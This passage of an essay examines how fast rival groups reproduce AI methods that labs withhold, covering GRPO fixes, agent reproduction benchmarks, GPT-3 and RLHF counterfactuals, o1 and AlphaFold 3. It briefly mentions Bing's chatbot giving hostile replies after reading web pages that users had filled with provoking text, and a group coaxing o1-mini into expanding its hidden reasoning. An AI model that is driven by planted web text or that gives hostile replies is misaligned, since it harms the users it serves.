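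GRPO also averages over the tokens within each answer before it combines the answers, so a token in an answer of 10,000 tokens counts a tenth as much as one in an answer of 1,000. As a result, the model learned too little from good long answers, and the algorithm barely discouraged rambling ones. Counting every token equally added only a point, but the team found it made training steadier.

The last fix brought the largest gain. If all 16 answers to a problem are right, or all are wrong, each reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. As the model improved, it got all 16 answers right on a growing share of the problems, which wasted part of each batch. The team had the system keep drawing problems until it had a full batch of 512 with both right and wrong answers. The final version beat DeepSeek's score with half as many training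 steps.

The public description was therefore enough for a capable group to reach about two thirds of DeepSeek's score. The remaining third depended on details that each take a few lines to explain. Yu and colleagues observe that small differences in data or settings can grow during reinforcement learning and lead to quite different results, which helps explain why these details mattered so much. They also cite other groups that had trouble reproducing DeepSeek's results, so their own first attempt was probably not unusually poor.

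The experiment does not show what DeepSeek did. DeepSeek may have used some of the same fixes or found others. Yu and colleagues also trained on their own set of 17,000 problems, which they had rewritten so that every answer was a whole number, and this may account for part of the difference from DeepSeek's score. The gains from the individual fixes are less certain than the total because they depend on the order in which the team added them and have no margins of error. It is unclear whether DeepSeek withheld the missing details on purpose or thought them too minor to mention.

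The team then published its code, problems and hyperparameters, so later groups did not have to repeat the search. If DeepSeek had wanted to keep its adjustments secret, it could have done so only until another group found and shared something that worked as well.

### Can AI agents fill the gaps?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a long task by itself, for example by writing code, running it and correcting the mistakes. If agents could work out missing details with few resources, it would matter less that authors leave them out.

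*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of this ability that OpenAI built. An AI agent receives one of 20 papers from the 2024 ICML conference and has to write all the code for the paper's experiments without seeing the authors' code. The evaluators then run the agent's code on a fresh machine.

PaperBench scores each attempt to reproduce a paper against a tree of requirements. At the top is the reproduction of the paper's main contributions, which is divided into smaller and smaller tasks until a grader can mark each one as met or not met. The 20 papers have 8,316 of these individual requirements in total. Some concern whether the code is correct, some whether it ran, and some whether the results match. Each branch receives the weighted average of the scores directly below it. If a branch has two requirements, with weights of 3 and 1, an agent that meets only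 the first scores 75% on it. A language model does the grading because a human expert would need tens of hours to grade a single paper.

The original authors helped write the requirements and supplied clarifications for each paper. The agents could read these clarifications, so they had some of the details that the papers left out. Starace and colleagues found that the authors' code often had bugs or covered only part of the paper, so it was not a complete substitute for the missing details either.

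The best agent in the main experiment used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and scored 21.0%. On three of the papers, people with or studying for machine learning doctorates scored 41.4% after 48 hours of work, counting the best of three attempts at each paper. OpenAI's o1 scored 26.6% on the same three papers. It led at first but made little progress after the first hour.

Those models are now several generations old, and the review *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (September 2026) warns that an older model's score is a poor guide to what a newer one can do. It cites MLE-bench, a test based on machine-learning competitions, where the best score rose from 17% in October 2024 to 64% in February 2026.

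Progress on PaperBench itself looks slower. In *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) reported a score of 33.7% for a team of agents that used the open-weight model GLM-5 and kept shared notes on what they had tried. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, scored 29.5%. Chen and colleagues used a different model as grader, so these scores are not strictly comparable with the earlier ones. But the GLM-5 agents cost only about $12 per paper, while Starace and colleagues had put the cost of a 12-hour attempt with o1 at about $400.

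The test by Salunkhe and colleagues addresses omissions more directly because it groups papers by what their authors released. They chose one central result in advance from each of 100 papers, and an agent succeeded only if it obtained that number within a set tolerance. They ran each of four agents once on every paper.

| What the authors released | Best agent's success rate |
|---|---|
| Code, data and weights | 41% |
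| Code and data, but no weights | 27% |
| Data, but no code | 15% |

The agents together succeeded in 73 of 400 attempts, or about 18%. This figure doesn't show the limit of current systems, since none of the four used a leading model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The differences between the groups are more informative, as all four agents did worst when they had no code to work from. The papers themselves may explain part of the difference, because authors who release no code may also write less complete descriptions or do work that is harder to repeat.

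Missing information explains only some of the failures. Even when the authors had released everything, more than half the attempts failed, and the average failed attempt used 29% of the available processor time. In 63 of the 400 attempts, the agent wrote out the method without checking any part of it against the numbers in the paper. Better models may well stop making some of these mistakes, and the top four kinds of failure were already rarer among the stronger agents. Recent models already score close to the maximum on CORE-Bench, an easier test that only requires an agent to rerun code known to work.

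*PAPERBENCHX* (2026), from the company UniPat AI, gave a similar test to a stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, using 93 published experiments in fields outside machine learning, such as chemistry, photonics and robotics. Astra earned an average of 59% of the available credit, but passed the 90% mark for a full reproduction on only 13 experiments. Agents often built and ran much of an experiment but failed to show that its result was valid. Researchers in those fields use more specialised software, so the scores may not carry over to AI papers.

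An agent may not need to recover the authors' method if it can find one that works as well. *Singularity-Bench* (2026) gives agents six tasks from the development of language models and compares the results with human-built systems on the same hardware. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did better than the human-built system on five tasks and about as well on the sixth, which was to train a model further after its initial training. In initial training, its method reached a perplexity of 12.77, compared with 14.17 for the method behind OLMo 2, an open model. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. None of the ten other agents matched the human-built systems on all six tasks.

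These results suggest that omitting small details from a paper gives a lab less of an advantage than it used to. An agent could plausibly discover fixes like Yu and colleagues' five by running experiments and looking at the graphs. But OLMo 2's methods are public, and an agent that improves on them hasn't necessarily matched a frontier lab's unpublished methods. An agent also can't deduce which books a lab licensed, and it needs processors to test its guesses. Details that matter only in very large training runs will therefore probably remain expensive to rediscover.

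## Would the research happen without a given lab?

Leaving details out of a paper slows down groups that try to copy the method, but not groups that discover it independently. People often defend working at a frontier lab, or publishing what it discovers, on the grounds that someone else would soon have done the same research.

The defence, often called the replaceability argument, has four premises:

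- several groups want the result
- they have the staff, data and computing power to get it
- they think the idea promising enough to pay for
- they would be in this position even without the lab's earlier work

If all four are true, removing one lab delays the result only until the next group finds it. But any of them can be false. A university may believe in an idea it can't afford to test, while a company with enough processors doubts the idea will work. A rival may be close behind only because its researchers have been reading the lab's papers for years.

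The argument also needs an estimate of how much later the result would have been found. A result would have "happened anyway" whether another group would have found it a month later or ten years later, but only the ten-year delay is long enough to matter much.

### Three comparisons

Suppose the lab behind Larch, the imaginary model from earlier, publishes its method of choosing training text in January. The counterfactual speed-up is the difference between two dates:

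speed-up = date another lab would otherwise have had the method − date it actually had it

The first of these dates depends on what the Larch lab would have done instead of publishing. The dates in this table are invented.

| What the lab does instead | When another lab has the method | Speed-up from publishing |
|---|---|---|
| Announces Larch's results but withholds the method | June | 5 months |
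| Does the work but tells no one | The following January | 12 months |
| Does not exist | The following March | 14 months |

In this example, the announcement alone saves rivals seven months, because they look harder for a method they know exists. Publishing the method saves them another five months.

It is harder to imagine what would have happened if the lab had never existed. Rivals would have lacked its earlier papers as well as this one, which would have slowed them down. But its researchers would have worked elsewhere, perhaps at a university, where they might have found the same method and published it. The field could then have had the method sooner than if the lab had existed and kept it secret.

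A person deciding whether to found or join a lab should compare the world with that lab to the world without it. A lab that has already done the research and is deciding whether to publish should compare publishing with saying nothing, or with announcing the result without the details. People often confuse these comparisons. Someone who says that Google would have built a model anyway is usually making the first one.

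Withholding the method also affects the world's most capable model less than it affects the rest of the field, because the Larch lab can still use the method in its own next model.

### How often scientists duplicate one another

Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz developed calculus independently, and Charles Darwin received a manuscript from Alfred Wallace that closely resembled his own unpublished theory of evolution. The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1961 that independent discovery is the usual pattern. He thought that other researchers had been working toward many of the discoveries credited to one person, and gave up when they saw the results in print. But famous examples can't show how common independent discovery is, because nobody keeps a matching list of the discoveries that only one person was pursuing.

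Surveys come somewhat closer to answering this question. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) cites a 1974 survey by the sociologist Warren Hagstrom, in which nearly two thirds of scientists said that someone had beaten them to a result at least once in their careers. Most of a scientist's results could still have had no close rival.

A better measure comes from structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. They upload each finished structure to a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which keeps it hidden until about the time the paper comes out, usually two to six months later. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2023) found 1,611 cases between 1999 and 2017 in which two or more teams had uploaded the same structure before any of them could see another's. These races involved 3,279 of 67,297 projects,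 or about 5%.

In these races the losing team had finished its work before the winner's result became public. Without the winner, other scientists would usually have had the structure within about half a year, so the replaceability argument is clearly right about these projects.

It may be right about many others as well, since 5% is a minimum. The count leaves out teams that were at an earlier stage when a rival published, teams that abandoned their projects without uploading anything, and teams that would have started a year or two later if the problem had still been open. Hill and Stein looked separately at teams that had collected data but not yet uploaded a structure when they lost. These teams took 1.3 years longer to get from data to upload than teams that lost at the last stage, partly because they expanded their projects to include something new, so their finishing dates don't show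 when they would have finished without a rival.

Scientists seem to overestimate the competition. Hill and Stein asked 915 structural biologists how likely a rival was to beat them between submitting a paper and publishing it. The average answer was 25%, but the actual rate in the archive's records was about 3%. OpenAI staff had a similar fear in early 2020, while they were holding back the GPT-3 paper. A senior member told Shevlane that the wait was stressful because it would have been very damaging if another group had published first. No other group announced a comparable model until a year after OpenAI's paper appeared.

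Rivals are most common where a project's importance is obvious in advance. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein predicted how many citations each protein structure would receive, using what researchers knew about the protein before they started work. Structures ranked near the top by predicted citations were 60% more likely to be in a race than those near the bottom, and teams finished them more than two months faster, though with lower quality.

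These findings probably apply best to AI research with a clear target. A structural biologist knows which protein to study and can tell when the work is done, much like a lab trying to raise its score on a well-known benchmark. The findings are less relevant to an idea whose value is uncertain until somebody spends millions of dollars testing it, such as very large language models in 2020.

### How early was GPT-3?

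OpenAI published its GPT-3 paper in May 2020. The model closely resembled its predecessor, GPT-2, but was far larger, and training it took about 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. In *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (Rethink Priorities, 2022), a study of GPT-3 and eight similar models, Ben Cottier asked how much later a similar model would otherwise have arrived.

He began by estimating when researchers would have expected a model of GPT-3's size, given what they knew just before OpenAI announced it. He extended the trend in computing power used to train earlier models until it reached GPT-3's level. The result depended on which models he included. The trend for language models reached that level 17 months after GPT-3 was published, while other choices gave 9, 22, 33 and 75 months. His weighted average of the five was 25 months.

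An average trend is a poor guide to what the biggest spenders will do, so Cottier also estimated when the trend would reach a tenth of the computing power GPT-3 used. He chose a tenth because models that used ten times more computing power than the trend were fairly common. The estimated date was only 2 months after GPT-3 came out.

His last estimate came from a researcher who had trained large language models at an AI safety lab. The researcher thought GPT-3 had probably led other labs to work on such models about a year earlier than they otherwise would have.

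| Basis of the estimate | Months early | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average trend in computing power | 25 | 30% | 7.5 |
| Upper range of the trend | 2 | 50% | 1.0 |
| One researcher's opinion | 12 | 20% | 2.4 |
| Weighted average | | | 10.9 |

Cottier concluded that GPT-3 had arrived 11 months early, with a 90% interval of 5 to 17 months.

Most of that total, 7.5 months, comes from the average trend, which he trusted less than the upper range and thought probably gave too late a date. The upper range, which he considered closest to what he wanted to know, had half the weight but contributes only one month. Nearly a third of the average trend's 25 months comes from the 75-month reading, which had only a tenth of the weight. Without the average trend, the other two estimates would average just under five months, the bottom of his interval. GPT-3 could easily have been only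 a few months early, especially since he acknowledged that the interval should probably be wider because some of the estimates rely on the same data.

Google and its sister company DeepMind already had the engineers, data and processors to build such a model. Cottier thinks they had not yet understood how useful it would be, or how predictably language models improve with size. Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, told him that someone else would inevitably have reached the same scale, but she couldn't guess when, because she didn't know whether Google would have made it a priority.

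The work therefore most likely happened early because OpenAI was willing to spend the money before its richer competitors were. Three of the four premises held, but other groups did not think the idea promising enough to pay for.

### What other labs gained

Cottier's best guess was that knowing about GPT-3 sped up Google and DeepMind's work on large language models by 6 months, with a 90% interval of 1 to 18 months. He started from his figure of 11 months and lowered it because Turc had found GPT-3 impressive as engineering but not surprising, and because leading labs had become more interested in language models since 2018. He then widened the interval because he knew almost nothing about either company's plans.

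Cottier estimates that another group would have needed the same six months to discover a model like GPT-3, or the scaling laws behind it, if OpenAI had not published its papers. OpenAI published the scaling laws, which are formulas for a model's loss like the one in the Chinchilla paper, in January 2020. Cottier took one six-month estimate from the other, so their agreement adds no support to either.

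The timing of later models gives some independent evidence. Cottier believes that OpenAI finished training GPT-3 around October 2019 and could have published it about four months sooner than it did. No other organization announced a comparable model until May 2021, a year after OpenAI's paper appeared, when the South Korean company Naver did.

But labs can keep a finished model secret. By December 2020, seven months after OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, DeepMind had trained a better model, Gopher. It did not reveal Gopher for another year. Some people at DeepMind had started working toward larger language models in late 2019, before GPT-3 was public. Geoffrey Irving, a senior researcher on the project, told Cottier that GPT-3 gave the project "an organizational push". So DeepMind would probably have built something like Gopher without GPT-3, but later.

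Cottier could not tell whether inside knowledge, the paper or the publicity that followed had influenced other labs. The paper attracted little attention outside the field, partly because OpenAI had written it to avoid hype. Searches for GPT-3 jumped about seven weeks later, when people with access to the API posted examples of the model writing working code. If the publicity changed minds at other labs, OpenAI could have withheld the whole method and still had most of the same influence on them by letting outsiders use the model.

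Cottier also estimated the value of particular details about GPT-3 to groups trying to build a similar model. These groups included EleutherAI, a volunteer collective that trained a smaller model, GPT-NeoX-20B, and Meta, which set out to replicate GPT-3 itself. OpenAI had published GPT-3's hyperparameters but not its training code.

| What outsiders had, or could have had | Estimated saving | 90% interval |
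|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of GPT-3: Google and DeepMind | 6 months | 1 to 18 months |
| Hyperparameters: cost of a replication | 8% of computing | 1% to 20% |
| Hyperparameters: EleutherAI | 2 weeks | 0 to 6 weeks |
| Training code: EleutherAI | 2 months | 1 to 6 months |
| Training code: Meta | 2 weeks | 1 to 6 weeks |

The 8% saving is a rough estimate. A researcher at an industry lab told Cottier that finding good hyperparameters takes perhaps 10% of the total computing for a large model. Cottier's own guess was 35%. He gave the researcher's figure three times the weight of his own, which comes to about 16%. He then halved that because other groups could have started from the settings of similar published models. For Meta's replication, which he thought cost about $6 million in computing, the saving would be around $440,000.

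The estimates suggest that experienced labs gain less from released code than small groups do. Cottier was 90% confident that code released a year or more after a model would speed up the leading labs' next models by no more than a month, since those labs had their own code.

The news that a model as large as GPT-3 worked probably saved a rival frontier lab months of work, while many of the details probably saved only weeks. GPT-3 may be unusual, because its main novelty was its size. That left little method to hide, and OpenAI had already published most of it. The details would help rivals more with a model like Larch, whose advantage lies in a technique they don't know.

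In May 2022, Meta completed OPT-175B, the first successful deliberate replication of GPT-3. By Cottier's count, this was 23 months after GPT-3's publication. Those 23 months overstate how long the method took to learn, because Meta's project lasted only about 78 days, including 33 days of training. For most of the period, labs capable of copying GPT-3 preferred to build something new. They produced nine models of the same general kind before OPT-175B, some larger and some trained in other languages. The estimated cost of the final training run also fell by a factor of about seven, from $12 million to $1.7 million, mainly because of better processors.

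EleutherAI, a smaller group, also wanted to replicate GPT-3 but couldn't get enough processors. Cottier found no GPT-3-like model that a university or volunteer group had built without help from a well-funded company. A frontier lab's competitors may be able to replace its work within months, but groups with smaller budgets have to wait for prices to fall or for someone to release a model's weights.

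### Small delays and shared excuses

Estimating the delay from one withheld paper at a time can badly understate the effect of a policy that covers all of a lab's papers. Suppose a lab withholds ten methods, each of which would take other groups two months to find. The estimate for each paper is two months, and the total delay is also about two months if ten teams can look for the methods at the same time. But if each method depends on the one before it, the total delay is 20 months.

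OpenAI did not release the software it had used to train GPT-3, so researchers at the chip company Nvidia had to work out how to spread such a large model over thousands of processors. Nvidia published its software, Megatron-LM, and at least four later projects used it, including those of Meta and EleutherAI. The release therefore saved more work in total than it saved the first group to use it.

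The replaceability argument can also understate the delay when several labs rely on it at once. Suppose that labs A, B and C would independently find a method in January, April and June, and that no other group would find it until July two years later. If B and C always publish, A can truthfully say that its silence delays everyone else by only three months. B and C can make similar claims. But if all three keep the method secret, other groups wait 30 months after A's discovery.

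The value of one lab's openness therefore depends on what the others do. A's decision to publish speeds up outsiders by three months if B and C are open, and by 30 months if they are secretive. It makes little difference to B and C, who would have had the method by June anyway. Now that several leading labs withhold their methods, a lab that still publishes probably does more for universities and small companies than it would have in 2018, when other labs were more likely to publish similar results.

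A lab can also create the competitors that make it look replaceable. By September 2022, Cottier had found 13 models of GPT-3's kind. Some of the groups behind them had presumably started because they had seen what GPT-3 could do, so the number of models is weak evidence that OpenAI's work made little difference. Even DeepMind's early start was not entirely independent, because Irving had worked at OpenAI until 2019.

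A fairer test would be based on what rivals were planning before the lab announced anything. Outsiders rarely have that information, as Cottier's very wide interval for Google and DeepMind shows. People who work at a lab can judge slightly better, but they have an interest in believing that their work would have happened without them.

### Christiano's defence of his own work

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made the replaceability argument about his own career. Between 2017 and 2020 he worked at OpenAI on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI later used to train ChatGPT and GPT-4. He hoped it would lead to safety research on harder problems, such as how people can supervise a system whose work they can't easily judge. Critics replied that RLHF had made language models more useful and profitable, and so had sped up the arrival of dangerous systems.

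In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) defended his work by arguing that other researchers would certainly have developed RLHF sooner or later. It became more valuable as models improved, so more people would have had a reason to try it. He also thought that simpler methods worked nearly as well, including supervised training, in which a model learns to imitate good answers. Safety researchers were a small part of the field and were not trying to speed it up, so he expected them to contribute little to its overall progress.

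He later estimated, in what he called a wild guess, that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent over those years and brought powerful AI a few days closer. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, disagreed sharply in the comments. He believed RLHF was the main difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had done as much for AI development as an extra $10 billion of investment. He also doubted that another group had been about to develop the method. He pointed out that among labs focused on building more capable models, only OpenAI and Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees had founded, had set up their own RLHF process by the time ChatGPT appeared. He put the gap between GPT-3 and ChatGPT at a year and a half, but it was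 two and a half years, which makes his point somewhat stronger.

Christiano thought ChatGPT had succeeded mainly because it was easy to use and because the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He argued that people would have found out soon anyway, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4. He also thought others would probably have developed RLHF without him, and named John Schulman's team at OpenAI as one that would have done the same work or something equally good. Habryka was not convinced by this example because Schulman was also motivated by safety and might have been persuaded not to do the work. He wanted examples of RLHF teams at other organisations that had no connection with Christiano.

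The two men disagreed less once they discussed dates. Habryka had put total investment in AI at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, so his $10 billion was an increase of 2% to 5%, which Christiano was willing to accept. Christiano guessed that if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT, artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) would have arrived one to four weeks later. Habryka's estimate was 8 to 16 weeks. Neither had much evidence for these numbers, which are for ChatGPT as a whole, and RLHF was only one part of it.

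In early 2023, Microsoft released a chatbot for its search engine Bing that became known for hostile and erratic replies. Habryka argued in the same discussion that Microsoft had apparently trained it with the best alternative to RLHF and got a product it could not sell. If so, the alternatives were much worse than Christiano had claimed. But Habryka relied on another writer's guess about how Microsoft had trained the model. Other commenters noted that the chatbot also read web pages, which users could fill with text designed to provoke it, and that earlier models without RLHF had behaved better. Microsoft may simply have trained it badly.

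Neither man estimated when an unconnected group would have developed RLHF, though their dispute largely depends on that date. The lack of outside teams before ChatGPT suggests a delay of more than a few days, but it would also make sense if the method had little commercial value until models became good enough, as Christiano believed. In that case, other companies might have adopted it quickly once they needed it.

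Another commenter objected that if RLHF was going to happen anyway, Christiano's work on it must have been neutral. Christiano answered that "Doing things sooner matters a lot", and that this is the main way anything has an effect in science and engineering. His defence depends on this answer, because he believed that having RLHF earlier let safety researchers start sooner on the problems it couldn't solve, and that this outweighed the days it might have taken off the time available to them.

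He also doubted that withholding the method would have delayed later advances by the full time it was withheld. He argued that people would have underestimated AI systems for longer, then invested more quickly once they found out what the systems could do, which would have cancelled most of the benefit. If he is right, withholding a method for six months might delay later advances by much less than six months. This weakens the case that small delays add up, at least when progress is slowed by a lack of interest that one striking product could end.

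## How quickly do others reproduce a method that a lab withholds?

Christiano and Habryka had to guess how long other groups would have needed to find RLHF. The timing is clearer in two cases from 2024. OpenAI announced o1, a reasoning model, but withheld its method. DeepMind described the method for AlphaFold 3, a model for biologists, but withheld the code and weights. In both cases, other groups had something comparable within about half a year.

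### OpenAI's o1

OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024 and released an early version the same day. The model works through a problem in a long written chain of thought before it answers. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, o1 solved 74% of the problems on the first attempt, compared with 9% for OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o.

A competitor could learn a fair amount from OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024). It disclosed that OpenAI had used large-scale reinforcement learning to improve the model's chain of thought, and it included sample chains of thought and charts showing that the model's AIME score rose steadily with more training and more time to think. It did not describe the algorithm, the training problems or the rule for rewarding answers.

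OpenAI also hid the chain of thought from users and showed them only a summary. Software developers still paid for the hidden text, and Willison expressed frustration at this in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*. OpenAI said it wanted to monitor the model's reasoning without first training it to look acceptable, and also cited user experience and competitive advantage.

Buck Shlegeris, in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* (2026), traces the method to the company's Q* project, which existed by November 2023. Shlegeris runs Redwood Research, an AI safety group, and knows many people at the labs.

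| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| By November 2023 | OpenAI has an early form of the method |
| September 2024 | OpenAI announces o1 |
| November 2024 | Moonshot AI releases k0-math, and DeepSeek offers a preview of R1 |
| December 2024 | Moonshot releases k1, and OpenAI announces a stronger model, o3 |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1 and Moonshot releases Kimi k1.5, both with reports on their training |

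Moonshot's k1.5 scored 77.5% on the AIME in the company's own tests, slightly above o1. *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning* reports that R1 did better than o1 on 5 of 11 benchmarks in DeepSeek's tests. Two other companies had therefore roughly matched o1 four months after OpenAI announced it, though OpenAI had already announced o3 by then.

The method was fairly simple, which helps to explain the speed. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an experimental version, R1-Zero, trained from the company's existing base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. DeepSeek told the model to write out its reasoning and then its answer. A program rewarded correct answers and the right format, and the GRPO algorithm used those rewards to update the model. DeepSeek gave it no human examples of reasoning to imitate. R1-Zero's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and it began to write longer answers and check its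 own work. For R1, DeepSeek added more training stages to make the output more readable and the model more useful for other tasks.

### Independent, prompted or already under way?

DeepSeek had begun some of this work before OpenAI announced o1. Its researchers had published the GRPO algorithm seven months earlier, in February 2024. GRPO simplified an algorithm that OpenAI researchers had published in 2017, and Google researchers had shown in 2022 that chains of thought improved a model's answers. DeepSeek therefore already had most of the methods it needed and a team that knew how to use them.

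The announcement probably still made a difference. No other lab released a comparable model during the about ten months that OpenAI kept the method to itself, but two labs did within four months of the announcement. Shlegeris has also heard that people at OpenAI wrongly assumed other companies already knew about reinforcement learning on chains of thought. If so, rivals had not understood how much they could gain from it.

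But the ten months and the four months aren't quite comparable. OpenAI presumably spent part of the ten months turning an early result into a working product, so there was less of a finished method to copy. DeepSeek also didn't release its V3 model until December 2024. If its researchers had trained R1 a year earlier, they would have had to start from a weaker model, and the results might have been unimpressive.

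Moonshot's progress looks more like a response to o1. According to Wallstreetcn's *Kimi hard against the full-blooded version o1 of multimodal* (2025), the company released its first reasoning model two months after OpenAI announced o1, and two better ones over the next two months. These dates don't rule out earlier work inside the company.

DeepSeek and Moonshot seem to have worked independently, since they published their reports at almost the same time and could not have relied on each other's. Both used a simple design without some of the more complicated techniques that other researchers were trying, such as searching through a tree of possible solutions. Moonshot first trained its model on long worked examples, while DeepSeek found with R1-Zero that reinforcement learning could succeed without them, as *Reinforcement Learning Heats Up* explains.

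Alternatively, DeepSeek may have copied OpenAI's models. Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, but gave no details. OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had proof, according to Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Says AI Industry Disruptor DeepSeek May Have Copied Its Work*. LeCun credited DeepSeek's new ideas and the published work it had built on.

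DeepSeek denied the charge. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, who reviewed the R1 paper for *Nature*, said in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* that he couldn't be certain R1 had learned nothing from OpenAI's outputs. But he added that other labs had since tried DeepSeek's recipe, and their results suggested that it worked well enough without those outputs. So copying might have saved DeepSeek some time, but it was probably not essential.

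DeepSeek would probably have built a model like R1 without o1, but later. How much later depends on its plans in the summer of 2024, which it has not published.

### AlphaFold 3

AlphaFold 3 predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules, including DNA and the small molecules used as drugs. DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs, which uses the model to develop drugs, described it in Nature on 8 May 2024. The paper explained the method and included detailed pseudocode, but DeepMind did not release the working code or the weights.

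Biologists could use the model through a free website, with a daily limit and a ban on commercial use. They could choose only from a fixed list of small molecules, so they could not test a new drug candidate. Hundreds of scientists signed a letter of protest to Nature, whose policy normally requires authors to make their code available. They argued that nobody could properly check the paper's claims or build on them without the code.

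Within days, DeepMind promised to release the code for academic use within six months. It did so on 11 November 2024 and let academics apply for the weights.

Two companies released similar models before DeepMind released AlphaFold 3's code. The Chinese company Baidu released HelixFold3 in August, and the startup Chai Discovery released Chai-1 in September. Both reported accuracy close to AlphaFold 3's on many tasks. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released Boltz-1 in November, a few days after DeepMind's code came out. Unlike DeepMind, they included the training code and allowed commercial use.

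The first of these models took less than four months, about as long as R1. But the teams had much more to work with than DeepSeek did. They had a full description of the method, and could get most of their training data from the Protein Data Bank, the public archive that Hill and Stein studied. They also knew how accurate their models needed to be. The episode shows how quickly skilled groups can rebuild a model from a good description, but it is weaker evidence of how quickly they can reproduce a method that a lab hasn't described.

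Academics who expected DeepMind to release the code by November, as it had promised, had less reason to write their own, but drug companies had as much reason as before, because DeepMind's licence excluded them. Two groups still finished their own versions before the promised release, so DeepMind's refusal to publish the code delayed others by a few months at most.

### How a withheld method spreads

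Rivals first learn that a result is possible. That knowledge probably helped the groups that followed o1, just as GPT-3 helped DeepMind's language-model project. A lab can hardly avoid revealing it if it wants to sell the model.

People also take knowledge with them when they change employers. They may not be free to reveal secrets, but they can't forget which ideas worked, and they have the tacit knowledge that papers leave out. RLHF probably spread from OpenAI to Anthropic partly this way. There are no good measurements of how much time a lab saves by hiring someone from a rival.

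Some information spreads without anyone changing jobs. Shlegeris says some companies track rumours about their competitors well enough that he often learns about one lab from friends at another. Researchers have occasionally told him things that sounded like important trade secrets.

A hacker could also steal the information. In 2023 one broke into OpenAI's internal communications and learned how its researchers designed their models, according to AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025). The hacker had no known ties to a foreign government, and that account does not indicate that the information reached another lab. Successful thefts might never become public, so it is hard to judge how common they are.

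### Learning from a model's outputs

When a company sells access to a model, competitors can send it thousands of questions and train their own model to imitate its replies, a technique called distillation. They don't need to know how the company trained its model, and the imitation can cost far less than the original.

OpenAI hid o1's chains of thought, the most useful part of its replies. A group of academics found a partial way around this within about ten weeks, according to *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024), a review of early attempts to reproduce o1. In the O1 Journey project, the group asked the smaller o1-mini to expand its summaries into full reasoning, then trained Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen-72B on the results. The trained model scored higher than o1-preview on the AIME.

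The group's model scored higher than o1-preview on this test, but it did not beat o1-mini, the model the group had copied. The group had reproduced some of the ability without discovering how OpenAI trained either model, and it would have needed OpenAI's next model to get any further by copying.

An earlier part of the same project used a model's outputs differently, to score each step of a solution. Some methods of training a reasoning model require these scores as well as a score for the final answer. The group found that scores based on o1-mini's judgements worked better than those from an existing automatic method. A lab that uses a rival's model to score steps may learn something about reasoning that the rival did not intend to share.

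Once DeepSeek had released R1's weights, other developers could train on its full chains of thought. DeepSeek used the same method to train several smaller models, which it also released. In its tests, one based on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model beat o1-mini on most of the benchmarks. OpenAI's decision to hide o1's reasoning therefore protected it from this kind of copying for about four months, after which developers could learn from R1, a model of similar quality.

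### Public tools and missing pieces

Nvidia's Megatron-LM is one of the best-documented examples of a company supplying what another withheld. It gave other groups a substitute for OpenAI's private training software. Nvidia first published it in September 2019, eight months before the GPT-3 paper, and had written the code to train an 8-billion-parameter model based on the design of GPT-2.

A model of GPT-3's size doesn't fit in one processor's memory, and would take far too long to train on one even if it did. Megatron-LM can divide the work by splitting the calculations within a layer among a few processors, giving different layers to different groups of processors, and running copies of the whole arrangement on separate portions of the text. All three methods require processors to exchange results, and dividing the work badly leaves many of them idle. In 2021 Nvidia's researchers published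 a paper on how to combine these methods across thousands of processors.

Meta, EleutherAI, AI21 Labs and the BigScience project all used parts of this code. Sid Black, who led much of EleutherAI's work, told Cottier that Megatron-LM was frustrating and slow to modify, but that it ran very fast and he was glad to have it. A graduate student who had reproduced GPT-2 told Shevlane that a high-school student could have done it with this code and enough money.

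The student was exaggerating, but he was right that groups that wanted a large language model now mainly needed money, whereas before they had needed engineers who could write this software. Cottier rated such tools 5 out of 5 for their importance to groups trying to build a model like GPT-3, higher than any other kind of public material. He gave 4 to the details that accumulate across different labs' papers, and 3 each to smaller open models and public datasets. The ratings are his own judgement, based partly on what the projects had used.

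Different groups can fill different gaps, so a lab may lose its advantage even if no single competitor works out the whole method. For example, Yu and colleagues found fixes for several problems while trying to reproduce R1. One problem was the limit on how far a token's probability can rise in one round, and DeepSeek later disclosed how it had set that limit in a revised version of its report. It had let a token become up to eleven times as likely, and warned that a lower limit could make the model worse. Yu and colleagues had found the right setting to change, although they allowed a rise of only 28%.

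A lab can withhold its code, data and settings, but it cannot stop Nvidia, a university or a Chinese competitor from publishing a substitute, so it is hard for one lab to keep a method secret alone. The secret would probably last longer if those groups stopped publishing too.

### What insiders know

Shlegeris tried to estimate how far outsiders are behind frontier labs. He imagined having a crystal ball that showed him everything he would otherwise know some months later. He asked how many months ahead it would have to show to be as useful for learning about AI as a job at a lab such as OpenAI or Anthropic.

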